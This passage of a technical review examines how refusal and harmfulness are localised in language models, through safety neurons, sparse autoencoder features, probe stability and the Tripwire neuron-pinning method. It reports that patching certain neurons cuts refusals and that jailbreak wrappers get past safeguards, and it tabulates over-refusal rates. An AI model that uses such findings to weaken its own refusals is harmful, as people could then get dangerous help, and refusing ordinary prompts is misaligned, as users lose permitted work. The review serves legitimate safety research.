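Stock refusal phrases fell more than refusals did in every model. On the new prompts, Gemma-4-31B used stock phrases 23.5 points less often, but its refusal rate, as scored by the judge, fell only 2 points, so it mostly still refused, but in different words. On the 472 harmful requests, however, its refusals fell almost as much as its stock phrases. In Qwen3.5-9B and its reasoning variant, refusals fell far less than stock phrases on both sets of prompts.

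The causal test helps to explain this. It measures the probability of the response's first word, so a neuron that promotes the opening "I cannot" can pass without affecting the decision to refuse. Judging complete responses for each neuron would avoid the problem but take far more computation. Li, Zhang and colleagues judged complete responses only when they changed all the confirmed neurons together, so their results cannot show which of those neurons affect the decision.

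They also repeated the search for images. They paired every image, harmful or harmless, with the same neutral request for a list of steps, so only the image could make the model refuse. They confirmed just 40 neurons across all ten models. Two models had none, although one of them refused so few of these prompts that there was little refusal to explain.

These neurons had large effects on held-out images from the same sources. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, changing a single neuron cut refusals by 40 points on those images but had no effect on images from new sources. In the other seven models with confirmed image neurons, the effect on refusals for images from new sources ranged from a fall of 6.3 points to a rise of 3.7. The researchers suggest that the neurons respond to visual patterns common in the images used to find them.

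A causal test can therefore confirm a neuron that responds to something other than harm. If a certain photographic style makes a model refuse, a neuron for that style does cause refusals on those photographs, so patching it reduces refusals while patching random neurons doesn't. Only new images, or harmless images in the same style, can reveal that the neuron responds to style rather than harm. The "how to" neuron Q could pass a causal test in the same way if the model's refusals partly depended on phrasing.

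Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety for images is spread out instead of concentrated in a few neurons. The small number of confirmed neurons fits this conclusion but is weak evidence for it, because redundancy would also produce a small number. They therefore also removed whole directions from the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Removing 5 directions related to harmful images reduced refusals by 33 points, compared with 11 for random directions. Removing 50 reduced them by 53 points, compared with 25, so the advantage over random directions grew only from 22 to 28 points.

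### When single neurons show no effect

Ganguli and Moraffah also ran into null results for single neurons, but interpreted them differently. Their mediation study pairs harmful prompts with harmless versions that differ in a word or two, and asks how much of the difference in the model's next-token predictions passes through a given component. Let $P_{\text{harm}}$ and $P_{\text{safe}}$ be the predictions for the two prompts, and $P^{M}_{\text{harm}}$ the predictions for the harmful prompt after component $M$ receives its activations from the harmless one. The indirect effect is

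$$\text{IE}(M) = \lVert P_{\text{harm}} - P_{\text{safe}} \rVert_1 - \lVert P^{M}_{\text{harm}} - P_{\text{safe}} \rVert_1 .$$

A positive value means that the replacement moved the predictions towards those for the harmless prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, values for the feed-forward parts of some late layers reached about 0.15, while those for most attention parts stayed near zero. Effects for small blocks of neighbouring coordinates were on the order of 0.0001.

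Ganguli and Moraffah found no significant effects from individual neurons but clear effects from larger components, and they take this as confirmation that a "highly sparse set of neurons" mediates harmful behaviour. The opposite conclusion is at least as plausible. If a few neurons were mostly responsible for the behaviour, replacing the blocks that contain them should have large effects. Small effects everywhere would suggest that many neurons contribute or that some compensate when others are changed.

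The average effect per pair doesn't show how many pairs are responsible. Qwen2.5-7B's feed-forward output has 3,584 coordinates, or 1,792 pairs. If the pairs' effects add up to 0.15, the average is about 0.0001 whether five pairs are responsible or all of them. A list of the largest individual effects would distinguish these cases.

The measure also captures differences between the prompts other than harm. When the harmful prompt asks about making a bomb and the harmless one about making a book, patching brings in information about books as well as the absence of danger. In the example they describe in detail, patching changed the most likely next token from "calor" to "shelter" in two late layers. They see this as evidence that the model bypassed its safeguards, but neither token looks like the start of a refusal or an answer.

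### Neurons that safety training changes

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, selected neurons without a probe. They started from Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, trained each to follow instructions, and then trained it further to prefer harmless responses. Both stages changed only multipliers on the feed-forward activations, so a neuron should keep its meaning and the two versions of a model can be compared neuron by neuron. Each neuron's change score is the typical difference between its activations before and after safety training, taken over $T$ tokens of generated text:

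$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(a_j^{\text{after}}(t) - a_j^{\text{before}}(t)\right)^2} .$$

The 20,000 highest-scoring neurons make up 2.9% to 5.7% of each model's total. To test them, Chen and colleagues ran both versions of the model on the same text. At every token, they copied these neurons' activations from the safety-trained version into the other, which then produced the next token. A separate model scored the harmfulness of the finished responses. The patched model recovered more than 90% of the safety-trained model's performance, while patching random neurons from the same layers had no effect. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, the 2025 conference version of the paper, makes the same claim for about 5% of neurons.

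The 90% figure depends on what counts as full performance. In Gemma-7B, the harmfulness score on one benchmark, where lower is safer, was −8.2 before safety training and −13.6 after it. Patching gave −12.6, which is 93% of the final score but only 81% of the improvement. On this stricter measure, patching recovered 67% to 104% of the improvement across the three models and four benchmarks in the 2024 version, with an average of 84%.

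Even 84% is a strong sufficiency result, but it looks more surprising than it is because the controls were random neurons. Chen and colleagues selected the neurons whose activations changed most, so copying those activations transfers much of what safety training changed. Copying random neurons alters the model much less because their activations changed much less. A fairer control would be a set of neurons whose activations changed just as much for a reason unrelated to safety.

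For comparison, the team also trained models to prefer more helpful responses and selected neurons in the same way. About 15,000 neurons appeared in both sets, or three-quarters of each if both contained 20,000. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the helpful version into the safe one made the responses more helpful and less safe, and copying in the other direction had the opposite effect. Neurons selected after training on reasoning or information extraction generally overlapped much less with the safety neurons. Most of the "safety neurons" therefore seem to be involved in how a model responds to users more generally, with their activation levels determining whether the response favors helpfulness or safety.

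When Chen and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, the selected sets overlapped by more than 95%. Their method scores each neuron separately, so it doesn't drop a neuron for being correlated with another, as an L1 fit can. If safety training changes ten near-duplicates by the same amount, all ten get the same score. But every run used the same starting model and training data, so the overlap is little evidence about whether another safety dataset would change the same neurons.

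Chen and colleagues selected 20,000 neurons and Li, Zhang and colleagues about 88, using different criteria. Chen and colleagues looked for a set large enough to carry the effects of safety training from one model to another, and such a set can include many neurons that matter little individually. Li, Zhang and colleagues required every neuron to have a measurable effect alone, which excludes neurons that contribute only in combination.

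Neither result explains what the neurons compute. Chen and colleagues looked at which words the highest-ranked neurons in Llama-2-7B promote and found nothing related to safety. One neuron promotes words about food, another conjunctions, and another closing brackets.

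## Are sparse autoencoder features a more stable choice?

Supposed safety neurons can be hard to interpret, so many researchers have turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). These small networks rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, so that a probe for harmfulness would pick out features about harm.

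### How an SAE works

Let $x$ be a vector of activations, such as the residual stream at one token. The SAE's encoder turns it into feature activations $f$, and the decoder uses them to rebuild $x$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and there are usually many more features than coordinates in $x$. Training minimises

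$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_j f_j ,$$

where the first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second is an L1 penalty that keeps most features at zero on any given token. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest feature activations.

A probe on SAE features is the same logistic regression as before, with $f$ in place of the neuron activations. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* fits one for harmfulness. If the probe also has an L1 penalty, that penalty limits how many features the probe uses across all prompts, whereas the SAE's penalty limits how many features are active on each token.

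Neurons are part of the model, so neuron 3593 in layer 26 is the same neuron however often a researcher refits the probe. SAE features come from training an SAE. Feature 500 in a retrained SAE has no connection to feature 500 in the old one, and the old feature may have no counterpart at all. The selection can therefore change because refitting the probe picks out different features from the same SAE, or because a new SAE has different features to select from. Using one published SAE for every experiment hides the second problem without solving it, much as fixing a random seed hides variation between runs.

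### How often do features recur?

To compare two SAEs, researchers usually measure the cosine similarity between feature directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, count a feature as recurring if its most similar feature in the other SAE has a similarity of at least 0.7. Several features can share a match, but requiring one-to-one matches gave nearly the same result. The threshold is far above chance, since two random directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream typically have an absolute similarity of about 0.04. It is also fairly lenient, because at 0.7 only about half of a feature's squared length lies along its match.

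*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. The SAEs had about 131,000 features each and were trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B. They shared only 30% of their features. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs with an L1 penalty did.

Gerasimov and colleagues then trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated each feature's chance of recurring, which averaged about 75%. The table compares several types of SAE with 16,384 features each. "Variance explained" is the share of the variation in $x$ that the reconstruction captures. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each feature.

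| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Features that recur in at least 95% of runs | Features that recur in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

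The L1 penalty makes SAE features more stable, even though an L1 penalty on a probe can make its selection less stable. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because the L1 SAEs reconstruct $x$ less accurately. But the SAEs in the second and third rows explain nearly the same variance, and the L1 SAE is still much more stable, although it uses almost three times as many features per token.

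Longer training reduces the share of features that almost never recur, but in the main TopK setting that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) used the same 0.7 threshold on Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million parameters. They trained three TopK SAEs for each of three values of $k$ and called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs. They found that 64.2% of features were stable at $k=64$, 55.7% at $k=128$, and only 3.4% at $k=256$.

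More than two-thirds of the features at $k=256$ never activated, but this explains only part of the collapse, since only about 16% of the features that did activate were stable. Pythia-70m's activation vectors have 512 coordinates, so an SAE with 256 active features is not very sparse. Many different sets of features could probably reconstruct the vectors about equally well.

The 64% and 52% figures for $k=64$ are not directly comparable. A feature with an 80% chance of recurring would match in both of two other SAEs 64% of the time, but would be well below the 95% that Gerasimov and colleagues require. In both studies, every SAE was trained on the same data in the same order, so the figures measure only the effect of different starting weights. Different training data could change more features.

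If refitting a probe kept 64% of its selection, as it did for the H-Neurons on trivia questions, and 75% of the kept features had a counterpart in a retrained SAE, only about 48% of the original selection would remain after both steps. This estimate assumes that the features a harm probe selects are as stable as average, but they may be more stable. In GPT-2, unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones, and automated descriptions of them were mostly about surface patterns, such as words starting with "Tro". Removing unstable features also worsened the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to offset their lower activity.

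### Why a subspace can recur when its features do not

Suppose some of a model's activations lie in a plane, spread evenly in all directions. One SAE learns three features in that plane, at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°, and another learns three at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can describe any point in the plane with at most two active features, and both give the same loss. The starting weights therefore determine which set an SAE learns.

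Each feature is 60° from the nearest ones in the other SAE, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them match. But the features of both SAEs span the same plane. If harmful prompts push the activations towards 0°, a probe on the first SAE can use one feature, while a probe on the second needs the features at 60° and 300° together. The two probes therefore select different features, and a different number of them, for the same harm signal.

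Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable features occupied fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions they spanned in one SAE accurately described the unstable features in another. The researchers also built artificial data in which 80 true features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a shared plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but the features they learned in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. A shared subspace is therefore enough to produce the instability, but it may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

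Lim and colleagues found that features with closer neighbours were more stable. A feature's closeness to its ten nearest neighbours predicted its stability with an AUROC of 0.816. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to offer many alternatives to each feature.

They also checked whether a crowded feature might just be matching some nearby direction. Stable features and their matches were active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. Lim and colleagues take this as evidence that a match recovers the feature itself rather than an arbitrary direction from a shared subspace. Both this account and that of Gerasimov and colleagues can be right, because Lim and colleagues checked only stable features, while Gerasimov and colleagues use subspaces to explain unstable ones.

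For harmfulness, comparing the directions that two probes read makes more sense under the subspace account than comparing their lists of features. In the plane example, the two lists share no features, but the selected feature directions in each list add up to a vector at 0°.

### Many of the features that recur are neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs. A transcoder also has sparse features, but it learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE learns to reconstruct a single vector. They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both closely match those of one neuron in the layer.

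In transcoders trained on Gemma 3 4B, these features were the most likely to recur with a new seed. The percentages below are calculated from the counts reported for the smallest and largest transcoders.

| Transcoder size | Neuron features that recur | Other features that recur | Share of recurring features that are neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 features | 94% | 9% | 78% |
| 1 million features | 91% | 1% | 48% |

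Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only neuron features recur. Other features rarely recur, but they make up about half of the recurring features in the largest transcoder. Neuron features are also rare in early layers. The finding may not fully apply to SAEs trained on the residual stream, which collects the output of many layers.

Neurons are therefore the more stable choice. The features that reappear when a transcoder is retrained are mostly ones the model already had as neurons. An L1 probe can also select arbitrarily among similar SAE features, just as it does among similar neurons. No study of harmfulness appears to have refitted a probe on SAE features and compared the selected sets, whether with the same SAE or a retrained one.

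### What do the features for harm respond to?

The largest published collection of safety features comes from Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SAIL*. They trained SAEs on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and described 1,758 features related to pornography, politics, violence or terror. These features are learned directions, although the paper sometimes calls them "neurons".

Weng and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of prompts to find these features. One prompt in each pair contains a sensitive concept, and the other is a language model's rewrite that removes the concept but keeps the rest as similar as possible. A feature qualifies if at least 75% of the prompts that activate it contain the concept and it is active on more than 20% of the prompts that contain the concept. The matched pairs rule out many differences in topic and phrasing, but not differences in style introduced by the language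 model that wrote the harmless prompts.

The number of safety features depended heavily on how sparse the SAE was. On the feed-forward output of layer 17, the results were:

| Active features per token ($k$) | Safety features found |
|---|---|
| 20 | 366 |
| 200 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0 |

The SAE with $k=2{,}000$ reconstructed the activations best but had no features that passed the filter, so the number of passing features cannot be a property of the language model alone. Weng and colleagues chose the setting that gave the most features and the most detailed descriptions. That makes sense for building a catalogue, but it does not show that the language model itself divides harm in the same way.

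The descriptions are helpful but imprecise. In a test, an AI model used each description to predict where the feature would be active. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with actual activity when the best of three models wrote the descriptions. Three features related to adult websites show why a description may not be enough. Two of them seem to respond to the form of the web address, and all three are nearly inactive on OnlyFans, which the model confidently identifies as an adult site. Weng and colleagues report early experiments in which changing some features altered the model's behaviour as expected, but they do not treat these as a systematic causal test.

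Most of these features also concern sensitive subjects. A feature for terrorist organisations, for example, could be as active on a history question as on a request to plan an attack.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons and transcoder features more directly. The two were about equally easy to interpret at their strongest activations, but neurons were noticeably harder to interpret across the full range, which includes the weak activations that a probe also reads. Transcoders were also better at representing very specific patterns. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers searched for the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected it. The transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for the neuron. Yet the neurons had an average AUROC of 0.988 on the same task, so a neuron can score almost perfectly in a sparse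 probe even if it mainly responds to something else.

SAE features have a real advantage in interpretability, then, but it is largest for narrow concepts. "Harmful" is a broad one.

### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether SAE features help a probe recognise harmful requests in new settings. They used Gemma 2 9B, with harmful prompts from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. Some harmful prompts were wrapped in text intended to get past refusals. Some harmless prompts contained a harmful request but asked only for something innocuous, such as a count of its words. The final test used other datasets and kinds of wrapping.

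A dense linear probe, which uses every coordinate of the residual stream, had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on the new data. The best single SAE feature did not fit the training set well. Probes with about 5 to 20 features came close to the dense probe on familiar data but did distinctly worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

The team had expected the opposite, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn shortcuts. Part of the problem is that the SAE discards relevant information. A dense probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of $x$ had an AUROC only 0.002 lower on familiar test data but 0.048 lower on the new data.

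The dense probe's success seems to conflict with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose probes missed most harmful prompts in new datasets. The training data may explain the difference. Smith and colleagues removed formatting differences between the two classes and included harmless prompts that contained harmful text, so dangerous words alone no longer predicted the label. They also measured AUROC, which a badly placed threshold does not affect, while Wang and colleagues measured accuracy.

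SAEs helped create that cleaner dataset. In an early version, only Alpaca contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating the classes. That feature is a real example of the phrasing neuron Q, and researchers could spot the flaw because the feature's meaning was readable. Smith and colleagues note that this makes the comparison somewhat unfair to SAEs, since the dense probe also benefited from fixing the dataset.

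In a discussion of these results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that they are weak evidence about the quality of SAEs. He said that even a perfect set of features might not make sparse probes generalise better, because harmful intent may not depend on just a few concepts. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that such a large gap suggests the SAEs failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a single concept in the model or because the SAEs are poor. Both explanations are discouraging for sparse selection, since a small set of features can't encode harm if it depends on many, and a probe can't select features the SAE lacks.

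The geometry of these data allows a single feature to detect harmful intent. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that a ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. The dense probe's AUROC of 1.0 shows that such a boundary exists for the training prompts. An SAE could in principle learn it, but the SAE's loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, not detecting harm.

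Results on other properties are similar. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes on 113 classification tasks. Each SAE probe was an L1 probe fitted to the features whose average activations differed most between the classes, usually 16 or 128 features. The SAE probes beat the best of five standard methods on only 2.2% of the tasks. They did no better on average with little data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

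They also tended to generalise worse. A feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, because it was not active on the French phrase. A harm feature with the same limitation would miss harmful requests in other languages.

Kantamneni and colleagues also show that a weak comparison can exaggerate the advantage of SAE probes. SAE probes that used each feature's maximum over all tokens beat probes that used only the last token on 19.6% of 60 tasks. When the standard methods could also combine information across tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%.

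No published study appears to have compared neurons and SAE features for harmfulness on the same model and data. Shabalin and Piotrowski come closest, having run the same 113 tasks, including toxicity, on neurons and transcoder features in eight comparisons across the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Neurons did at least as well in every comparison. A dense probe is therefore the best choice for accuracy, and there is no good evidence that switching from neurons to learned features would make a sparse probe more accurate.

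### Mapping features back to the model

A researcher could also use an SAE to interpret the signal and then translate the result into parts of the model. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, did this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They fitted a probe to SAE features from several layers of Gemma 2 and multiplied its weights by the decoder matrix. If $u$ holds the probe's weights on one layer's features, the result is

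$$w = W_{\text{dec}}\,u ,$$

which has one entry for each coordinate of $x$. They selected the coordinates with the largest entries, about 3% of the total, and retrained only the model weights connected to them.

O'Brien and colleagues call these coordinates neurons, but they appear to belong to the vector that enters the feed-forward layer. In Gemma 2 2B, that vector has 2,304 coordinates, while the layer has 9,216 neurons. The translation is also approximate, because the decoder describes what a feature adds to the reconstruction, while the probe depends on the encoder, which determines which inputs activate the feature.

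In the plane example, this step would remove the disagreement between the two SAEs, because both probes translate to the same direction. O'Brien and colleagues did not test whether that happens with real SAEs. They found that the translated weights for one layer hardly changed when they fitted the probe with different combinations of other layers, but they used the same SAE and data each time.

Their accuracy figures do not show clearly whether the SAE helped. In one place they report 93% to 100% for the SAE probe and 100% for a probe on raw activations. In another they report about 80% for the SAE probe and about 60% for the raw-activation probe.

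The retraining results are mixed as well. In the 2B model, the share of sycophantic answers to philosophy questions fell from 90% to 50%, but guessing between the two possible answers would also give 50%. On political questions, the share rose from 50% to 80%. Selecting coordinates with a probe on raw activations gave similar results (54% on philosophy and 86% on politics), and the study had no control with randomly chosen coordinates. The experiment shows that features can be used to select what to retrain, but not that they work better than a simpler probe.

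### Cost

Neurons are already part of the model, and fitting a probe to them takes little computation beyond running the prompts. An SAE must be trained separately for each layer, typically on hundreds of millions of tokens or more, although researchers can use published SAEs for some models. Researchers who want to know what neurons or SAE features respond to also need descriptions of them. Weng and colleagues cut the cost of checking feature descriptions by about 55% by having the AI model predict activity for segments of text instead of single tokens.

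Testing stability multiplies the compute needed, because each new seed requires another SAE. Lim and colleagues offer a screen that uses six statistics from a single SAE, including crowding, to predict which features are stable, with an AUROC of 0.87. A classifier trained on Pythia-70m worked almost as well on larger Pythia models, so researchers may not need several SAEs for every model they study.

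Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled features from several SAEs and built a new one from those that recurred most often. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary TopK SAE and had fewer unstable features, but building it still requires training the original SAEs. For a team that only wants to detect harmful prompts, a dense probe avoids both the SAE training and the unstable features. The extra work of using an SAE is easier to justify for finding flaws in a dataset or forming hypotheses about what a probe has learned.

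## Which selection procedures give neurons whose identity can be trusted?

If a single L1 fit can return different neurons from nearly the same data, one remedy is to fit the probe many times and keep only the neurons it selects almost every time. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) turns this idea into a procedure with a bound on false selections.

### Stability selection

1. Draw a random half of the prompts, without replacement.
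2. Fit the L1 probe to that half and record which neurons it selects.
3. Repeat this about 100 times with new random halves.
4. Keep every neuron whose selection frequency, the share of fits that select it, is at least a chosen cut-off $t$, such as 0.9.

When neurons outnumber prompts, the 100 fits take about 25 times as much computation as one fit to all the data. The language model only has to process the prompts once.

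Let $q$ be the average number of neurons selected per fit and $p$ the number of candidates. The expected number of irrelevant neurons that pass the cut-off is then at most

$$\frac{q^2}{(2t-1)\,p} .$$

For $q = 10$, $p = 348{,}160$ (Gemma 3 4B) and $t = 0.9$, the bound is about 0.0004 false neurons on average. Even a probe that selects 527 neurons per fit would keep at most one false neuron on average.

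The bound is easiest to derive when the prompts are repeatedly split into two halves and a probe is fit to each half. Under the assumptions below, the probe selects a given irrelevant neuron in one half with probability at most $q/p$, and in both halves with probability at most $(q/p)^2$. A neuron that appears in a fraction $t$ of all fits must appear in both halves of at least a fraction $2t-1$ of the pairs, which is 80% of pairs when $t$ is 90%. An irrelevant neuron does this with probability at most $(q/p)^2/(2t-1)$, and multiplying by $p$ gives the bound.

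The derivation assumes that the prompts are independent draws, which near-duplicate prompts violate. It also assumes that the probe does no worse than random guessing, which is usually safe. Its third assumption, exchangeability, is doubtful because it requires the probe to treat all irrelevant neurons alike. In a language model, an irrelevant neuron that responds to crime reports will correlate with harm neurons and get selected far more often than one that responds to closing brackets. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that the assumption is "perhaps stronger than one would wish". The figure of 0.0004 may therefore be far too low for a real model.

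*Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) removes this assumption by always fitting both halves of each split. But its bound limits a different quantity, the number of neurons that pass the cut-off although a single fit is unlikely to select them, so it doesn't cover irrelevant neurons that a single fit is likely to select.

In *2D Stability Selection*, Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2026) simulated that case with 100 observations of 1,000 variables. Five variables were relevant, and ten irrelevant ones correlated with them strongly enough to violate Zhao and Yu's irrepresentable condition. The lasso selected those ten in 47% of half-samples on average, compared with 56% for the four weaker relevant variables. A cut-off of 0.9 would typically reject both groups, and a cut-off low enough to keep the relevant variables might also admit the irrelevant ones. Drawing more half-samples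 doesn't help, because resampling prompts doesn't change the correlations between variables.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann's partial answer is to increase each variable's penalty by a random amount in every fit. They prove that this can find the right variables even when the irrepresentable condition fails, but the proof doesn't cover near-duplicate neurons because it requires that no small group of variables be nearly redundant.

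### Good neurons that all fail the cut

Suppose that three interchangeable neurons carry a real harm signal, and that each fit selects one of them at random. Over 100 fits, they might be selected 34, 33 and 33 times. All three would miss the 0.9 cut-off, even though every fit selected a neuron that carries the signal. Statisticians call this vote splitting. Lowering the cut-off $t$ doesn't solve the problem, because the bound only holds for $t$ above 0.5.

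Even an empty stable set is therefore compatible with a strong signal.

### Selecting groups

An elastic net reduces vote splitting because its L2 penalty encourages similar neurons to enter together, and how much it helps depends on the strength of that penalty. Suppose each half-sample has 200 prompts in the earlier example, where two equally good neurons have a correlation of 0.95 and the L1 penalty is 0.5.

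| Penalty | Average selection frequency of each neuron |
|---|---|
| L1 only | 62% |
| Nine parts L1 to one part L2 | 73% |
| Equal parts L1 and L2 | 99% |

Only the last of these gets both neurons past a cut-off of 0.9.

The L2 part can also keep out irrelevant neurons. In a simulation by Nouraie and colleagues, an elastic net excluded the ten misleading variables, but they also show that an L2 penalty can make selection worse. In Zhao and Yu's example, an irrelevant variable blends two relevant ones. If the two relevant variables have equal weights, an L2 penalty can't correct the selection. The blend correlates with the label more strongly than either relevant variable, so any penalty that excludes the blend excludes them too.

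A researcher can also group the neurons before selecting any. In cluster stability selection, Faletto and Bien count a cluster as selected whenever a fit selects at least one of its members. The three interchangeable neurons then have a combined selection frequency of 100%. A bound like Shah and Samworth's still holds, with clusters in place of neurons. The researcher reports the cluster and can use a weighted average of its members' activations as a single input, with more weight on the neurons selected more often.

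The correlations used to cluster neurons should come from text other than the dataset described earlier, in which harm and phrasing don't go together. In that earlier dataset, neuron Q, which responds to "how to" questions, and neuron H, which responds to harm, have a correlation of 0.73 because both track the label. Clustering neurons with correlations above 0.7 would merge them, and the resulting cluster would look stable even though it mixes harm with phrasing.

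*Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (Zhang, Bien and Taeb, 2025) compares the subspaces that two selected sets span instead of using fixed clusters, so replacing a variable with a near-duplicate counts as almost no change. For single variables, the similarity score is the squared correlation. Two of the paper's two-gene sets share no genes, so their Jaccard overlap is zero, but the genes pair up with correlations of 0.974 and 0.994. If the pairs are otherwise uncorrelated, the sets score 1.94 out of a possible 2.

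Their method returns several interchangeable sets instead of one. In a synthetic example with a cut-off of 0.8, ordinary stability selection selected no variables, cluster stability selection selected eight, and their method selected twelve and had by far the lowest prediction error. Reporting several sets suits a harm probe because it shows which neurons can replace each other. They also object that an elastic net often keeps many redundant variables from a group, making its selection harder to interpret.

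### What knockoffs add

Stability selection limits the expected number of false selections. Knockoffs limit their expected share of the selected set, known as the false discovery rate.

The method builds an artificial copy of each neuron that has the same correlations with the other neurons but uses no information about the labels. A probe, here with an L1 penalty, then chooses among the originals and the copies. Each neuron's score is the size of its own weight minus the size of its copy's weight:

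$$W_j = |w_j| - |\tilde{w}_j| .$$

An irrelevant neuron is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so the number of copies that win by at least a given margin estimates how many irrelevant neurons do. The method picks the smallest margin at which this estimate, plus one, is at most a target share of the neurons that beat their copies by at least that margin.

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied knockoffs to SAE features that predict the sentiment of film reviews. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, 129 of 512 features passed, so at most 11 knockoff copies can have beaten their originals by the margin that a feature needed to pass. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but a feature can also fail because the test had too little power to detect a real association.

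The guarantee depends on knowing how the features vary together. Enkhbayar approximated this with a normal distribution, although SAE features are often zero. The method also needed more examples than features, so Enkhbayar cut 32,768 features to the 512 most active and used 4,096 sentences. A harm study with 400 prompts would have to discard more than 99.9% of a million neurons before applying the method.

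Near-duplicate neurons remain a problem for Enkhbayar's construction. If two standardised neurons have a correlation of 0.97, each neuron's copy must have a correlation of at least 0.94 with its original, so the probe can barely distinguish the copy from the original. Because the construction makes every copy equally close to its original, one highly correlated pair weakens the test for all the neurons. The copies are also random, so a new draw can change the selection, and Enkhbayar ran everything with a single seed.

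### Tripwire

*Tripwire* claims statistical rigour more explicitly than the other harmfulness studies discussed here. Zhao and colleagues use 200 harmful requests, 200 everyday instructions and 200 exam questions, and put every neuron through four steps.

1. They keep neurons whose average activation is higher on the harmful requests than on the everyday instructions.
2. They test whether the difference is statistically significant, using a version of the t-test that allows unequal variances. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then sets the significance threshold so that false discoveries should make up at most 5% of the neurons that pass.
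3. They remove general-purpose neurons. With average activations $\mu_h$ on harmful requests, $\mu_s$ on everyday instructions and $\mu_u$ on exam questions, they calculate
$$\rho = \frac{\mu_u - \mu_s}{\mu_h - \mu_s}$$
and drop any neuron with $\rho$ above 0.5. For example, averages of 3.0, 1.0 and 2.4 give $\rho = 0.7$, so the neuron goes.
4. They rank the rest by AUROC and keep about the top 1,000 or 2,500.

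The method then holds each selected neuron at its average activation on harmful requests, which is meant to make the model refuse. One version does this only when a detector flags a prompt as suspicious, and another does it for every prompt through a permanent edit to the weights.

Zhao and colleagues also compared their selection with thresholded probes, and in both cases held the selected neurons fixed on every prompt. In the table, "harmful answers" is the share of jailbreak prompts that succeeded, "answer quality" is the MT-Bench benchmark score, and "over-refusal" is the share of ordinary MT-Bench prompts that the model refused.

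| Model | Selection | Neurons | Harmful answers | Answer quality | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 0 | 43.0% | 4.94 | 0% |
| | Probe, strict cut-off | 3,589 | 3.3% | 4.23 | 8.8% |
| | Probe, looser cut-off | 7,568 | 2.9% | 3.82 | 18.8% |
| | Tripwire, small | 1,001 | 6.3% | 4.70 | 2.0% |
| | Tripwire, large | 2,503 | 0.8% | 4.31 | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0 | 33.1% | 6.60 | 0% |
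| | Probe, strict cut-off | 10,811 | 0.1% | 4.08 | 50.0% |
| | Probe, looser cut-off | 17,234 | 0.1% | 3.15 | 22.5% |
| | Tripwire, small | 1,000 | 1.1% | 5.22 | 8.8% |
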